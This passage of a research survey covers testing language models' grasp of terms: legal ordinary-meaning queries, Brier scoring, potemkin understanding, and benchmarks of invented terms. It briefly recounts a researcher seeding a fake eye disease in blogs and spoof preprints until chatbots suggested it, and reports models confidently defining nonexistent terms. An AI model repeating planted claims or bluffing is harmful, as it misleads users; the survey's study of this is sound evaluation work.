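Newsom's main reason was that models are trained on everything from Hemingway to gossip magazines and comment threads, so he thought they could predict how people ordinarily use words. He also noticed a difficulty in *Deleon*, where he entered the same prompt twice and got slightly different answers, according to United Policyholders' *AI and Insurance Policy Interpretation After Snell v. United Specialty*.

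Some legal scholars see that variation as useful. Engel and McAdams, in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, argue that a distribution of replies is better evidence than a single best reply. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo 100 times whether "vehicle" includes things such as a bus, a bicycle or a skateboard, and compared the replies with a survey of more than 2,800 English speakers. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) adds that models disagree with one another much less than people do. It also argues that lawyers can measure a model's uncertainty to decide when to rely on it.

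Agreement among models is an advantage only when people agree too. If people are evenly split over the trampoline, ten models that all answer yes give a misleading picture of ordinary usage. Critics also doubt that models can observe usage as Newsom supposed. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, think models probably draw more on what people write about words, in dictionaries and online discussions, than on how people use them.

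Purushothama and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-4 and open models with up to 70 billion parameters, on 138 invented insurance disputes adapted from real policies. In one, a policy covers damage to a car and its accessories, and the question is whether a satellite navigation system in the car counts as an "accessory". In an earlier study, 1,338 Americans had answered yes, no or "can't decide" to the same disputes, with about 30 people judging each one. The team asked the models about each dispute in nine ways. Some versions reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", some offered lettered options, and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement.

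The answers depended heavily on the form of the question. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute produced the same verdict in all nine forms. Unanimity is a strict test, though, and one form contains a double negative that is hard even for people. GPT-4 was unanimous on only five of the 138 disputes, but gave the same verdict in at least seven forms on 125 of them. Still, when the team dropped the four forms that most often changed the verdict, the other five all agreed only 33% of the time. Some models' answers hardly varied with the dispute, and six of the 15 gave the same answer to at least 92% of the disputes when asked a plain yes-or-no question.

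The team also compared the models' probabilities for "covered" and "not covered" with the share of people who thought the policy covered the loss. GPT-4 did best with the plain yes-or-no question, reaching an R² of 0.60, which means that a straight line through its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in people's answers. The largest Llama model trained to follow instructions reached 0.52, and no other model got above 0.27. With the most favourable cutoff, GPT-4's probabilities matched the human majority on 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

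GPT-4's answers sometimes differed greatly from people's. One policy covered a sudden flow of water from an internal source, and the policyholder's bathtub had leaked paint. GPT-4 gave "covered" a probability 0.85 higher than "not covered", but only 17% of people agreed that the leak was covered.

If GPT-4's probabilities had been calibrated to human opinion, the line that Purushothama and colleagues fitted to its answers would have run from 0% of people saying "covered" at a probability of 0 to 100% at a probability of 1. The line instead runs from about 31% to about 83%, so GPT-4's answers were much more extreme than the opinions of the people whose usage it was supposed to reflect. This isn't a direct measure of overconfidence. The team warns against treating the probability of a word as the model's confidence, and GPT-4 had to give a verdict without being asked how far people would agree.

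The models were also old and, except for GPT-4, had little training beyond text prediction and instruction following. Purushothama and colleagues chose them because Newsom's argument relied on the training text. They report that a 2026 follow-up study found GPT-5's answers fairly robust to rewording when it reasoned first, but still not well correlated with human judgements. If that holds for newer models, consistent answers will be a poor guide to whether a model knows how people use a word.

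### Choosing a reading without being sure of it

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) objects to the framing of Newsom's question, even if a model could answer it reliably. "What is the ordinary meaning of landscaping?" assumes that there is one. The word could mean changing land for its appearance or maintaining its natural features, among other things, and a judge would normally compare such readings and justify a choice in public. A model that just answers the question hides the alternatives. The paper calls this ambiguity collapse, in which a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate interpretations and bypasses the process of people arguing about it.

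A word is ambiguous if it has several separate meanings, and vague if one of its meanings has an unclear boundary. "Tall" is vague, since no exact height makes someone tall. The distinction matters for an answer key because stating the intended meaning removes ambiguity but not vagueness. Even if a question specifies that "landscaping" means changing land for its appearance, it may be unclear whether a trampoline counts.

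Gur-Arieh and colleagues concede that models must often choose one interpretation to be useful, and that doing so is a problem only when it causes harm. Someone who asks for help with a garden doesn't want a list of possible meanings. So a fair test of calibration should not penalise a model just for choosing. A model could answer that a trampoline is landscaping and, when asked, estimate that 55% of people would agree. If a survey then found that 55% did agree, the model would have chosen an interpretation without overstating how many people share it.

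They also describe a practical way to detect borderline cases. A content moderation system can judge the same post under several paraphrases of one policy and send it to a human if the verdicts differ. Such inconsistency counts against a model in court, but here it shows which cases need a person's judgement.

### Scoring a model against divided usage

Suppose a survey finds that 60% of experts use definition A of a term, 30% use B and 10% use C. Researchers ask two models which definition a randomly chosen expert would give. One model assigns probabilities of 95%, 4% and 1%, and the other assigns 60%, 30% and 10%.

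The Brier score can compare them. With more than two possible answers, it adds up the squared errors over all of them:

Brier = Σₖ (pₖ − oₖ)²

Here pₖ is the probability the model gives definition k, and oₖ is 1 for the definition the expert uses and 0 for the others. The formula is Brier's original form. The table shows the score for each kind of expert and the average over all experts. For comparison, it also includes a model that gives each definition a probability of one third.

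| Model's probabilities for A, B and C | Expert uses A (60%) | Expert uses B (30%) | Expert uses C (10%) | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 95%, 4%, 1% | 0.004 | 1.824 | 1.884 | 0.74 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.260 | 0.860 | 1.260 | 0.54 |
| One third each | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.67 |

Lower scores are better, so the model that matches the experts' split does best. The model that puts nearly all its probability on A does worse than one that has no information about the split, even though A is the most common definition.

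An answer key that accepted only A would reverse the ranking. Every model would then get the score in the "Expert uses A" column, and the nearly certain model would win, with 0.004 against 0.260. Baan and colleagues found the same problem when they scored a perfect predictor of human disagreement against the majority choice.

No model can average below 0.54 here, because the experts disagree. The nearly certain model's extra 0.20 is the sum of the squared differences between its probabilities and the experts' shares (0.35² + 0.26² + 0.09² ≈ 0.20). Researchers should compare terms by this excess rather than by the raw score.

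The method depends on surveying enough people. With only ten experts, the standard error on a share of 60% is about 15 percentage points, so a model could appear miscalibrated because of who happened to reply. With 100 experts, the standard error is about 5 points, and with the 30 or so people per insurance dispute, it is about 9.

The wording of the question matters just as much. A model that gives 95% to A is overconfident if it was asked which definition a random expert would use, but may be reasonable if it was asked which definition is the most common, because A is. Neither question is about which definition is best, and a survey can't settle that, because the 10% who use C might have good reasons.

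## Testing whether a model can use the concepts it defines

A model that can define a term may still misjudge what falls under it. Mancoridis and colleagues found that after defining a concept correctly, the models they tested failed 28% to 40% of questions that required using it, depending on the task. The study didn't record the models' confidence, so it can't show miscalibration, but adding that measurement would be fairly easy.

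### Keystone sets

An exam can test whether someone understands a concept with only a few questions, even though the concept applies to endless cases. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, when the middle line should have seven, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two good questions will reveal the mistake.

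They state the idea formally. Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function f that labels each string in X as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f\*, is correct, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings such that, for every f in F_h,

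if f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S, then f = f\*.

A person who gets the whole keystone set right must therefore understand the concept. But a model might have an interpretation that no person would hold, and could then agree with f\* on all of S and still be wrong elsewhere. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend, and calls each string that the model gets wrong a potemkin. If models can have such interpretations, passing an exam designed for people doesn't show that they understand the subject.

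The framework assumes a single correct interpretation, so it doesn't suit terms that experts use in different ways, such as "hallucination". It also treats a model's interpretation as fixed, but models often classify the same example differently on different tries.

### Thirty-two concepts, seven models

Mancoridis and colleagues used a single keystone question in their experiment, which was to define the concept. They chose 12 literary techniques (such as haiku and slant rhyme), nine game theory concepts (such as Pareto optimality) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). Seven models defined all 32 concepts. The researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves and accepted 211 (94.2%).

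The models then did three kinds of task. In classification, they had to say whether an example was an instance of the concept. Each literary or game theory concept had five true and five false examples, some written by economics PhD students or taken from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended. In generation, models had to write an instance that met extra conditions, such as being about friendship and including the word "gravity". In editing, they had to change an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one, such as by filling a gap in a haiku.

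For each task, the paper reports a "potemkin rate" based on how often a model answered wrongly about concepts it had defined correctly. The overall rates were 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing. The main table of the published version gives 0.44 for classification, which looks like a misprint because the seven models' rates in that table average 0.55 and the appendix also gives 0.55.

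These three numbers are not all on the same scale. Guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate for classification to give a guesser a score of 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 28% of the answers were wrong. The other two rates were not doubled. The appendix mentions doubling only for classification, and the counts confirm this. GPT-4o's rate for generating game theory examples was 0.78, or seven wrong out of nine, with one example for each of nine concepts. If that rate had been doubled, it would mean three and a half wrong examples, which is impossible.

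The next table gives the share of wrong answers on the ordinary scale. The rows for the three domains are simple averages of the seven models' rates.

| Domain | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| All answers | 28% | 40% | 40% |

Misunderstood concepts probably don't fully explain the very high figure for generation in game theory. One task was to write a three-by-three payoff table with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, and a model could understand Pareto optimality but still miscount. The overall figure for editing also comes mostly from game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 edits. Classification is the best of the three tasks for studying concepts, because it requires little besides applying the definition.

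DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the seven, misclassified 9% of the game theory examples, the lowest rate of any model. But it misclassified 41% of the examples of psychological biases, tied for the highest rate. This fits the idea that reasoning helps when a model can work out the answer from the definition, though results from one model are weak evidence.

### Models that disagree with themselves

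A model that misuses a concept might have a consistent but wrong idea of it, or no stable idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five instances and five non-instances of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own example and asked whether it was an instance. The answer did not match the original request in 11% of cases. The paper doubles this rate and reports it as an incoherence score of 0.22. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself on 52% of its game theory examples, which is close to chance.

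A contradiction proves that the model made at least one mistake, but a model can also be consistently wrong. For example, a model with the wrong syllable count for a haiku would write bad haiku and then approve them. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself in only 2% of cases, yet misclassified about 24% of the examples in the main test. The examples it wrote itself may have been easier to judge, but inconsistency seems unlikely to explain most of its errors.

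The difference matters for calibration, because sampled confidence would reveal a wavering idea of a concept but not a consistently wrong one.

The paper's last test needs no human graders. A model first answers a question from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. If the answer is right, the model writes five related questions, answers each one, and writes a second version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then grades the answers. It should accept the originals and reject the altered ones, but it did the opposite in 31% of its grades. The paper doubles this figure too, and reports a rate of 0.62.

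In one example, Claude correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather and another person's mother's grandfather were brothers, and correctly answered that the two people were third cousins. But when Claude graded this answer, it rejected it.

Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound because the test can miss mistakes. When a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade was wrong. The same model produced both, so it made a mistake in either case. But if it gives a wrong answer and then accepts it, the test doesn't count a mistake. The true number of mistakes is therefore at least as high as the number of unexpected grades.

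The argument is sound for mistakes in general, but not every mistake comes from misunderstanding a concept. A model might make an arithmetic error, or alter an answer without making it wrong. Graders also had to reject any answer whose reasoning wasn't completely correct, so a model could fail over a small detail. The lower bound is 31%, and the 0.62 is a score relative to guessing, not an error rate.

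### Would people do better?

The paper claims that no human would define a concept correctly and then fail in these ways. This is its weakest point, because the researchers didn't test any people. Mancoridis and colleagues say that anyone who truly understood the concepts would handle the tasks easily. In one of their examples, GPT-4o explained that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, but couldn't name a possible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. (Any length between 5 and 9 would do.) It is hard to imagine a person doing that, but the researchers picked their examples to show mistakes people wouldn't make, and other tasks in the study were much harder. Many people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet, for example, would struggle to write one.

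People also memorise definitions they don't understand. Chen, Grimm and colleagues point out in *Machine understanding* that psychologists and educators often distinguish understanding from rote memorisation. Some students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium but can't find one in a simple game, so a definition alone isn't a keystone set for people.

Mancoridis and colleagues partly accept this. They say we might not believe a student understands the quadratic formula until we have seen the student apply it a few times. So they simulated stricter keystone sets, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications. After a correct definition alone, models had a 19% chance of getting ten further classifications right. Requiring four correct classifications as well raised this to 40%. They call the gain modest, though it doubles the chance of success. If every model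 had been 72% accurate on every concept, the chance of getting ten in a row right would have been only about 4%, so the models must have handled some concepts much better than others.

The answer key for psychological biases is another weakness. Three psychologists, hired through a freelancing site, read 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. They judged whether each post showed a given bias, and the majority view became the correct answer. Some of the models' "errors" may therefore be reasonable disagreements, since the psychologists could split two to one. But removing this domain would lower the share of wrong classifications only from about 28% to 25%, so the gap between defining concepts and using them doesn't depend on it.

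One can also test understanding without assuming anything about how people go wrong. In *Understanding Understanding*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) propose drawing questions at random from a defined subject. To count as understanding the subject, a person or model must average above a pass mark, such as 0.7, and almost never give a ridiculous answer. Answering "I don't know" earns more or less credit depending on the question.

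This approach takes many questions. To be 95% sure that a model gives ridiculous answers less than once in a thousand times, a researcher would need to see it answer about 3,000 random questions without a ridiculous answer. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest reducing the number by asking for explanations, because someone who can explain an answer should be able to answer many similar questions. The potemkin results are a reason to doubt that this works for models, since GPT-4o could explain the triangle rule but failed to apply it.

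### Evidence from newer models

The seven models in the main test date from 2024 and early 2025. Nobody seems to have published a re-run on 2026 models, so the rates may not apply to current ones. Later studies of other tasks suggest the gap has persisted in some models but varies widely.

*CORE* (2025) found that when models failed a maths exercise, they could usually still describe the concept behind it correctly. Because it checked only failed exercises, it doesn't show how often a model that knows a definition will fail to use it.

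*KLEAR* (2026) comes closer to measuring this, using sets of Korean questions that require the same knowledge but make it progressively harder to apply. For three Korean models, failures to apply knowledge rose from 37% of all failures at the easiest level to 77% at the hardest. The researchers also gave eight models the relevant knowledge along with the question. Accuracy at the hardest level still ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%, so some models were much better than others at applying knowledge they had been given.

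A newer model also did better in *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), which tested models on a game about firms competing over location. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy about 30% of the time but carried one out only once in 135 attempts. Under one condition, GPT-5-mini described a correct strategy 25.9% of the time and carried one out equally often. The paper says this completely closed the gap between describing and acting, but its table still lists a 14.8% gap for that condition, apparently because the correct descriptions and correct actions often came from different attempts. Comparing averages can hide such a gap, so a test should pair each definition with its own cases.

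Some of these failures may have little to do with concepts. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, models can write a correct algorithm and then fail to follow it, but the problem goes away if they run the algorithm as a program. Here the model seems to have the right method but make mistakes carrying it out. A test of concepts should therefore use cases that need very little calculation.

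### Writing boundary cases

A good boundary case starts from a definition that is nearly right. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) show two ways to produce such definitions in bulk in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*. They started with the 5,381 definitions of software terms in an international standard. Where possible, they removed a limiting phrase, such as "of a neural network" from the definition of "hyperparameter". Otherwise they replaced important words with related ones, using a measure of word similarity to avoid both synonyms and obvious nonsense. This gave them 4,618 altered definitions that still sounded plausible.

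They asked five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, whether each original and altered definition was correct. Most models reliably spotted the altered definitions but also rejected many of the originals. Opus 4.6 tended to make the opposite mistake, noticing problems but accepting the definition anyway. A test needs original definitions as well as altered ones, because a model that rejects everything would get a perfect score on the altered ones.

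A model that rejected an original wasn't necessarily wrong. The prompt didn't specify which standard to use, and the standard defines a hyperparameter as a variable for setting up and training a neural network. A model could fairly object that other kinds of machine learning have hyperparameters too. As with "hallucination", the question should specify whose definition to use.

The next step is to turn a nearly right definition into a question about a boundary case. For example, if a definition of the metre omits "in a vacuum", a researcher can ask whether the distance light travels through water in 1/299,792,458 of a second is a metre. The incomplete definition implies that it is, but light travels more slowly in water and covers only about 75 centimetres in that time.

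The cases should also be new to the model. Chen and colleagues imagine a program that predicts how far an object falls by looking up stored measurements, and another that uses Newton's formula. The lookup program might score higher on a test, because the formula ignores air resistance, but it can't predict the distance for a time that has no stored measurement. Similarly, a model may classify a textbook example correctly because the answer was in its training data. Changing the names and numbers makes this less likely.

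Finally, about half the correct answers should be yes, so that a model that always says yes scores no better than chance. If several people answer the questions to check the answer key, their scores will also provide the human comparison that the potemkin study lacks.

### One item with confidences

Suppose the term is "strictly dominant strategy", from game theory. A strategy is strictly dominant for a player if it gives that player a higher payoff than each alternative, whatever the other players do. Three wrong definitions are plausible:

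- **Ties allowed:** the strategy is never worse than the alternatives and is sometimes better. (This is a weakly dominant strategy.)
- **Highest payoff:** the strategy offers the largest payoff the player could get.
- **Beats the opponent:** the strategy always gives the player more than the opponent.

Ann chooses Top or Bottom, and Ben chooses Left or Right. Ben gets 6 whatever happens. The question in each case below is whether Top is strictly dominant for Ann. Her payoffs are listed first for Left, then for Right.

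| Case | Top | Bottom | Correct answer | Ties allowed | Highest payoff | Beats the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 3 | 4, 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | 9, 1 | 4, 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| C | 3, 2 | 2, 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Among these four definitions, cases A and C form a keystone set, so anyone who holds one of the four and gets both cases right must hold the correct one. If someone wrongly says yes to A, their answer to case B shows whether they allow ties or just look for the highest payoff.

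The researcher first asks the model to define the term and give a probability that the definition is correct. The researcher then presents each case in a separate conversation, so that the model can't copy its earlier answers, and asks for a yes or no and a probability that this answer is right. That probability should be at least 50%, since a model that thinks its answer is probably wrong should give the other one.

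Here are invented results for two models.

| Question | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Right, 98% confident | Right, 98% confident |
| Case A | Wrong, 95% | Wrong, 55% |
| Case B | Right, 97% | Right, 97% |
| Case C | Right, 97% | Right, 97% |

Both models define the term correctly and get one case in three wrong, so their potemkin rates are identical. Their answers are also consistent with the same mistake, allowing ties. But Model 1's confidence in its three classifications averages 96%, about 30 percentage points above its accuracy, and its Brier score is 0.30. Model 2's confidence averages 83%, about 16 points above its accuracy, and its Brier score is 0.10. Only Model 2's confidence indicated that case A might be a problem.

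Three cases can't show that either model is miscalibrated in general. Testing that would take many terms, and the results for definitions and cases should be reported separately. The potemkin rate leaves out terms that a model defined wrongly, but the calibration figures should include them, because a model that is unsure of a definition should also be less sure of the cases. The figures should also include some ordinary cases, since a model that is overconfident on boundary cases might still be well calibrated on the cases people usually ask about.

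Misunderstanding one term can cause a model to get several answers wrong, so 100 terms with three cases each provide less information than 300 unrelated questions. Researchers should calculate the margin of error from the variation between terms, or it will be too small.

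## Testing with technical terms that do not exist

Much of the work of writing an answer key for definitions is choosing which definition to accept. Researchers can avoid this by asking about a term that nobody uses. "Entermolecule chemistry" has no experts and no rival definitions, so a model that defines it as an established term must be wrong. A good answer is that the term is unknown, or a guess labeled as a guess. These questions test whether a model recognizes that it doesn't know a term, not whether it understands real concepts.

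### Over-claiming in people

Psychologists used this method on people long before language models existed. In 1972, the survey researchers Phillips and Clancy asked consumers how familiar they were with items that did not exist. *The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) developed the idea into a general test. People rate their familiarity with 150 items, 30 of them invented, on a scale from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6. The items come from ten fields, including physics, literature and consumer products. In the first study, students claimed at least some familiarity with 44% of the real items and 25% of the invented ones.

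These two rates give two scores. Accuracy is how well someone separates real items from invented ones, and bias is how readily they claim to know any item. Paulhus and colleagues found that accuracy correlated with scores on an IQ test and bias with narcissism. *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* (Keller, Bieleke and colleagues, 2021) disputes the link to personality, but the scoring doesn't depend on that link.

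Two details matter for testing models. Students claimed to know less when the researchers warned them that some items didn't exist. Partial knowledge may also make people more likely to over-claim, since someone who has heard of chlorine might think they recognise the invented item "cholarine".

In 2012, the international school survey PISA asked 15-year-olds how well they understood 16 mathematical terms (listed in FFT Education Datalab's *Who are the world's biggest bullshitters?*, 2019). Most were real, such as "cosine", but "proper number", "subjunctive scaling" and "declarative fraction" were invented. The pupils only had to rate their understanding, whereas tests of language models usually ask for an explanation.

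### How PhantomBench works

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested 23 models on invented items. The full set has 62,411 items, of which 36,901 are terms from medicine, science and law. The other 25,510 are names, mostly of events but also of some creative works and places.

To make a term, the program first blends parts of real words, such as the start of "enteric" and the end of "macromolecule" to form "entermolecule". It then replaces half the words in a real term with blended words or words from other terms, so "nuclear chemistry" can become "entermolecule chemistry". For events, it joins a common pattern to a rarer name, as in "Battle for Wagner".

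Some of these combinations happen to be real terms, so Jung and Gonen searched Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents, and discarded every combination that appeared in it. This removed 31,001 of the 109,573 candidates. Dolma ends in 2023, so a few newer real terms may remain. A web search flagged 4.6% of a sample as real, but excluding those terms changed no failure rate by more than about one percentage point.

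The main questions are whether the item exists, what it means, when it originated or happened, and where. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then classifies each answer as abstaining or not. Abstaining includes expressing doubt, asking for context, suggesting that the user meant another term, and making a hedged guess from the term's parts. On 120 sample answers, Gemini's labels agreed with those of four human annotators about as well as the annotators' labels agreed with one another.

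### Denying that a term exists, then defining it

The table shows how often Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of the newest models in the study, failed to abstain on a subset of 1,060 terms and 1,200 names.

| Question | Invented terms | Invented events, works and places |
|---|---:|---:|
| Does it exist? | 6.3% | 9.0% |
| What does it mean? | 41.6% | 30.8% |
| When did it originate or happen? | 14.1% | 14.3% |
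| Where did it originate or happen? | 27.1% | 27.7% |

The model rarely accepted that an invented term existed when asked directly, but it often explained one when asked for its meaning. Both questions covered the same 1,060 terms, so the model must have explained at least 374 (35%) that it did not accept as real when asked directly. Ignorance alone can't account for this, because the model could express doubt about these terms but still defined them.

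The model explained invented terms 11 percentage points more often than invented names, but it did almost equally well on both when asked for dates and places. Of the 13 models and reasoning settings in the main comparison, 12 had a lower failure rate for terms than for names when asked for dates, and 11 did when asked for places. When asked for meanings, 10 of the 13 had a higher failure rate for terms.

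The better results on dates and places may not reflect better knowledge. A model can say that an abstract term has no particular date or place of origin, which Jung and Gonen count as abstaining even if the model assumes the term is real. The higher failure rate on meaning could come from a separate weakness with concepts or from the way the terms were built.

### Reading a term from its parts

One of the invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a doctor would probably take the phrase to mean dermatitis caused by levamisole. A model that gives this definition is reading the term reasonably, even if it wrongly presents the term as an established diagnosis. The name of an invented festival gives far fewer clues to its meaning.

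How often models explain a nonexistent term seems to depend on the kind of term. On average, the six models that Jung and Gonen tested on the full set explained 47% of invented disease names, such as "hemophilia lymphoma", but only 22% of the terms in a medical group that includes made-up single words such as "Clutterine". All six had a lower rate on the second group.

The difference between scientific and everyday names was larger in an earlier test. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) made up names for non-existent species and medicines by mixing words from real names, and had language models invent businesses, events and products. All 13 models accepted the species and medicines as real more often. GPT-4o accepted 66% of them, compared with 19% of the businesses, events and products.

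Here too, the parts of a name can help a model produce an answer. A Claude model described the invented plant *Koponeniella brandegeei* as a flowering plant of the genus *Koponeniella*, native to Mexico. The name gives the genus but not the native country. However, the two sets of names also differed in subject and in how the researchers made them, so the results can't show how much of the difference comes from the readable parts of names.

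A test of concepts could include more made-up single words. For compound terms, a grader could check for details that can't be inferred from the words in the term, such as how common a disease is or who discovered it.

### What the question takes for granted

"What does X mean?" presupposes that X means something. People don't usually ask about words they have never seen, so a model could reasonably treat the question as some evidence that the term exists.

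But questions about dates and places also assume that the term exists, and Gemini 3.6 Flash failed on them less often. Jung and Gonen suggest that a question about meaning leaves more room for a plausible answer than one about a date. Models also did worse on questions about a term's uses, related terms and the origin of its name than on questions about dates and places, which fits this explanation.

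Researchers could measure the effect of the wording by also asking, "Does X have an established meaning, and if so, what is it?" They could also warn the model that some terms are invented, as Paulhus and colleagues warned their students.

Models differ greatly in how readily they accept a false premise. Arena, a site that compares models, reports results from BullshitBench, a set of 100 nonsensical questions built from real technical terms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected the premise 91% of the time. GPT-5.4, the best OpenAI model tested, did so 48% of the time, and the weakest models only 2%. The models date from early 2026 or before. Arena concludes that developers can train models to detect nonsense, so a high failure rate on invented terms need not be permanent.

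### Size, reasoning and specialist training

Larger models didn't reliably do better on invented terms. In the Qwen 3 family, the failure rate on meaning fell from 23% at 1.7 billion parameters to 8% at 14 billion, then rose to 14% at 32 billion. Llama's rate rose from 26% at 8 billion parameters to 51% at 70 billion. Size may not be the only reason for Llama's increase, since the smaller model was version 3.1 and the larger one was 3.3. When Bang and colleagues compared those two versions at 70 billion parameters, the newer one accepted 41% of invented names and the older one accepted 24%.

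Jung and Gonen report that reasoning models failed more often than ordinary ones. For example, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 explained 67% of the invented terms. But they didn't compare reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, so other differences in training could be responsible.

More reasoning seemed to help one model. GPT-OSS-20B explained 55% of the nonexistent terms at its low reasoning setting and 41% at medium. But at medium it ran out of space before answering about a fifth of the questions, and the study left those out. On BullshitBench, more reasoning didn't reliably help, and Arena found that it made several families of models worse.

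Specialist training had mixed effects. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3, failed on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model. But BioMistral failed more often than the general Mistral model on medical terms (76% against 67%), and the legal model SaulLM failed more often than Mistral on legal terms (90% against 64%).

People can have a similar problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* describes experiments by Stav Atir and colleagues in which people who thought they knew more about a topic were more likely to claim knowledge of made-up information about it.

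### Do invented terms predict behaviour on rare ones?

Few users will ask about invented terms such as entermolecule chemistry, so the test is useful mainly if it predicts how models handle real but rare terms. Jung and Gonen compared abstention on invented items with abstention on real items that appear at most 15 times in Dolma. The correlation was 0.78 across 64 combinations of model, question and type of item, compared with only 0.31 when the real items were common.

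This supports using invented terms to find out which models tend to bluff about rare ones. But the correlation combines terms with names, and it partly reflects general differences in how often models abstain. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the rates are equal.

If a model knows a rare but real term, it should define it rather than abstain. Its failure rate on invented terms therefore doesn't measure how many of its definitions of rare terms are wrong.

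### When a made-up term gets into print

Chatbots that search the web do better, according to Jung and Gonen, probably because a search for an invented term finds nothing. That protection disappears if someone has written about the term.

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tested this with an invented eye condition called bixonimania. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she describes planting the word in blogs and spoof preprints, one of which thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. Chatbots began to suggest bixonimania as a diagnosis, though only after suggesting more likely conditions. An article in a peer-reviewed journal then cited it as an emerging condition, which made it look even more credible.

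A check that searches recent documents for a term would now find "bixonimania" and wrongly count it as a real condition. Publishing a list of invented terms risks a milder version of this problem, because the list may end up in training data. Jung and Gonen plan to release their program so that others can generate new terms.

### Separating caution from knowledge

As with altered definitions, a test needs real terms as well as invented ones, or a model could get a perfect score by always abstaining. In practice, three of the models that abstained most on invented items, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on common real ones. Researchers also need a way to combine the results on real and invented terms.

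Paulhus and colleagues used signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals. Let H be the share of real terms that a model explains, and F the share of invented ones. The theory gives two scores:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.95) ≈ 1.64. A higher d′ means the model is better at separating real terms from invented ones. A higher c means it is more cautious, and a negative c means it leans towards explaining. The table shows three hypothetical models.

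| Model | Explains real terms | Explains invented terms | d′ | c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 95% | 40% | 1.9 | −0.7 |
| B | 95% | 6% | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| C | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 0.7 |

C is no better than A at telling real terms from invented ones. It explains fewer invented terms only because it is more cautious, and it also refuses to explain 40% of the real ones. A test with only invented terms would make B and C look almost equally good. By the same formula, the students' overall rates of 44% and 25% give a d′ of about 0.5.

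The percentages for A and B on invented terms are close to Gemini 3.6 Flash's results on meaning and existence. The 95% for real terms is assumed, so 1.9 and 3.2 are not measurements of that model.

The real terms must also be hard enough that models fail to explain some of them. According to *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), d′ mostly reflects how cautious a model is when the hit rate (H) is near 100%. If every model can explain "cosine", a more cautious model will explain fewer invented terms while still explaining all the real ones, and will seem to discriminate better. Including rare real terms shows whether caution also makes a model explain fewer real terms.

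A model can have a high d′ and still give wrong definitions. In this example, a wrong explanation of a real term counts towards H, because the score measures only whether the model treats the term as real.

### From abstention to confidence

Abstention is only a crude measure of confidence. A model that assigns a 55% probability to a term being real and one that assigns 99% might both explain the term, and the test would score them the same. Paulhus and colleagues distinguish over-claiming from overconfidence for a similar reason, since measuring overconfidence requires people to estimate how likely they are to be right.

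In a better test, the model would give the probability that each term is established, with real and invented terms mixed together. The Brier score is the average squared error of these probabilities. An invented term counts as 0, so a probability of 95% gives a squared error of 0.90, while 20% gives 0.04. Researchers could also calculate d′ at several cut-offs, as Paulhus and colleagues did with their familiarity ratings.

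Studies that use nonexistent terms would still need to report calibration and discrimination separately. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) reports that changing a model's temperature affects both how cautious it is and how well it tells right answers from wrong ones.

The share of invented terms in the test also affects how calibrated a model appears. Suppose 95% of the terms users ask about are real. A model that can't tell real terms from invented ones could sensibly assign each term a 95% probability of being real. If half the terms in the test are invented, that model will look overconfident by 45 percentage points, even though its estimate would be well calibrated in ordinary use. Researchers should therefore tell the model what share of the terms are invented, or use a share close to that in ordinary use.

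## Testing how quantities are defined

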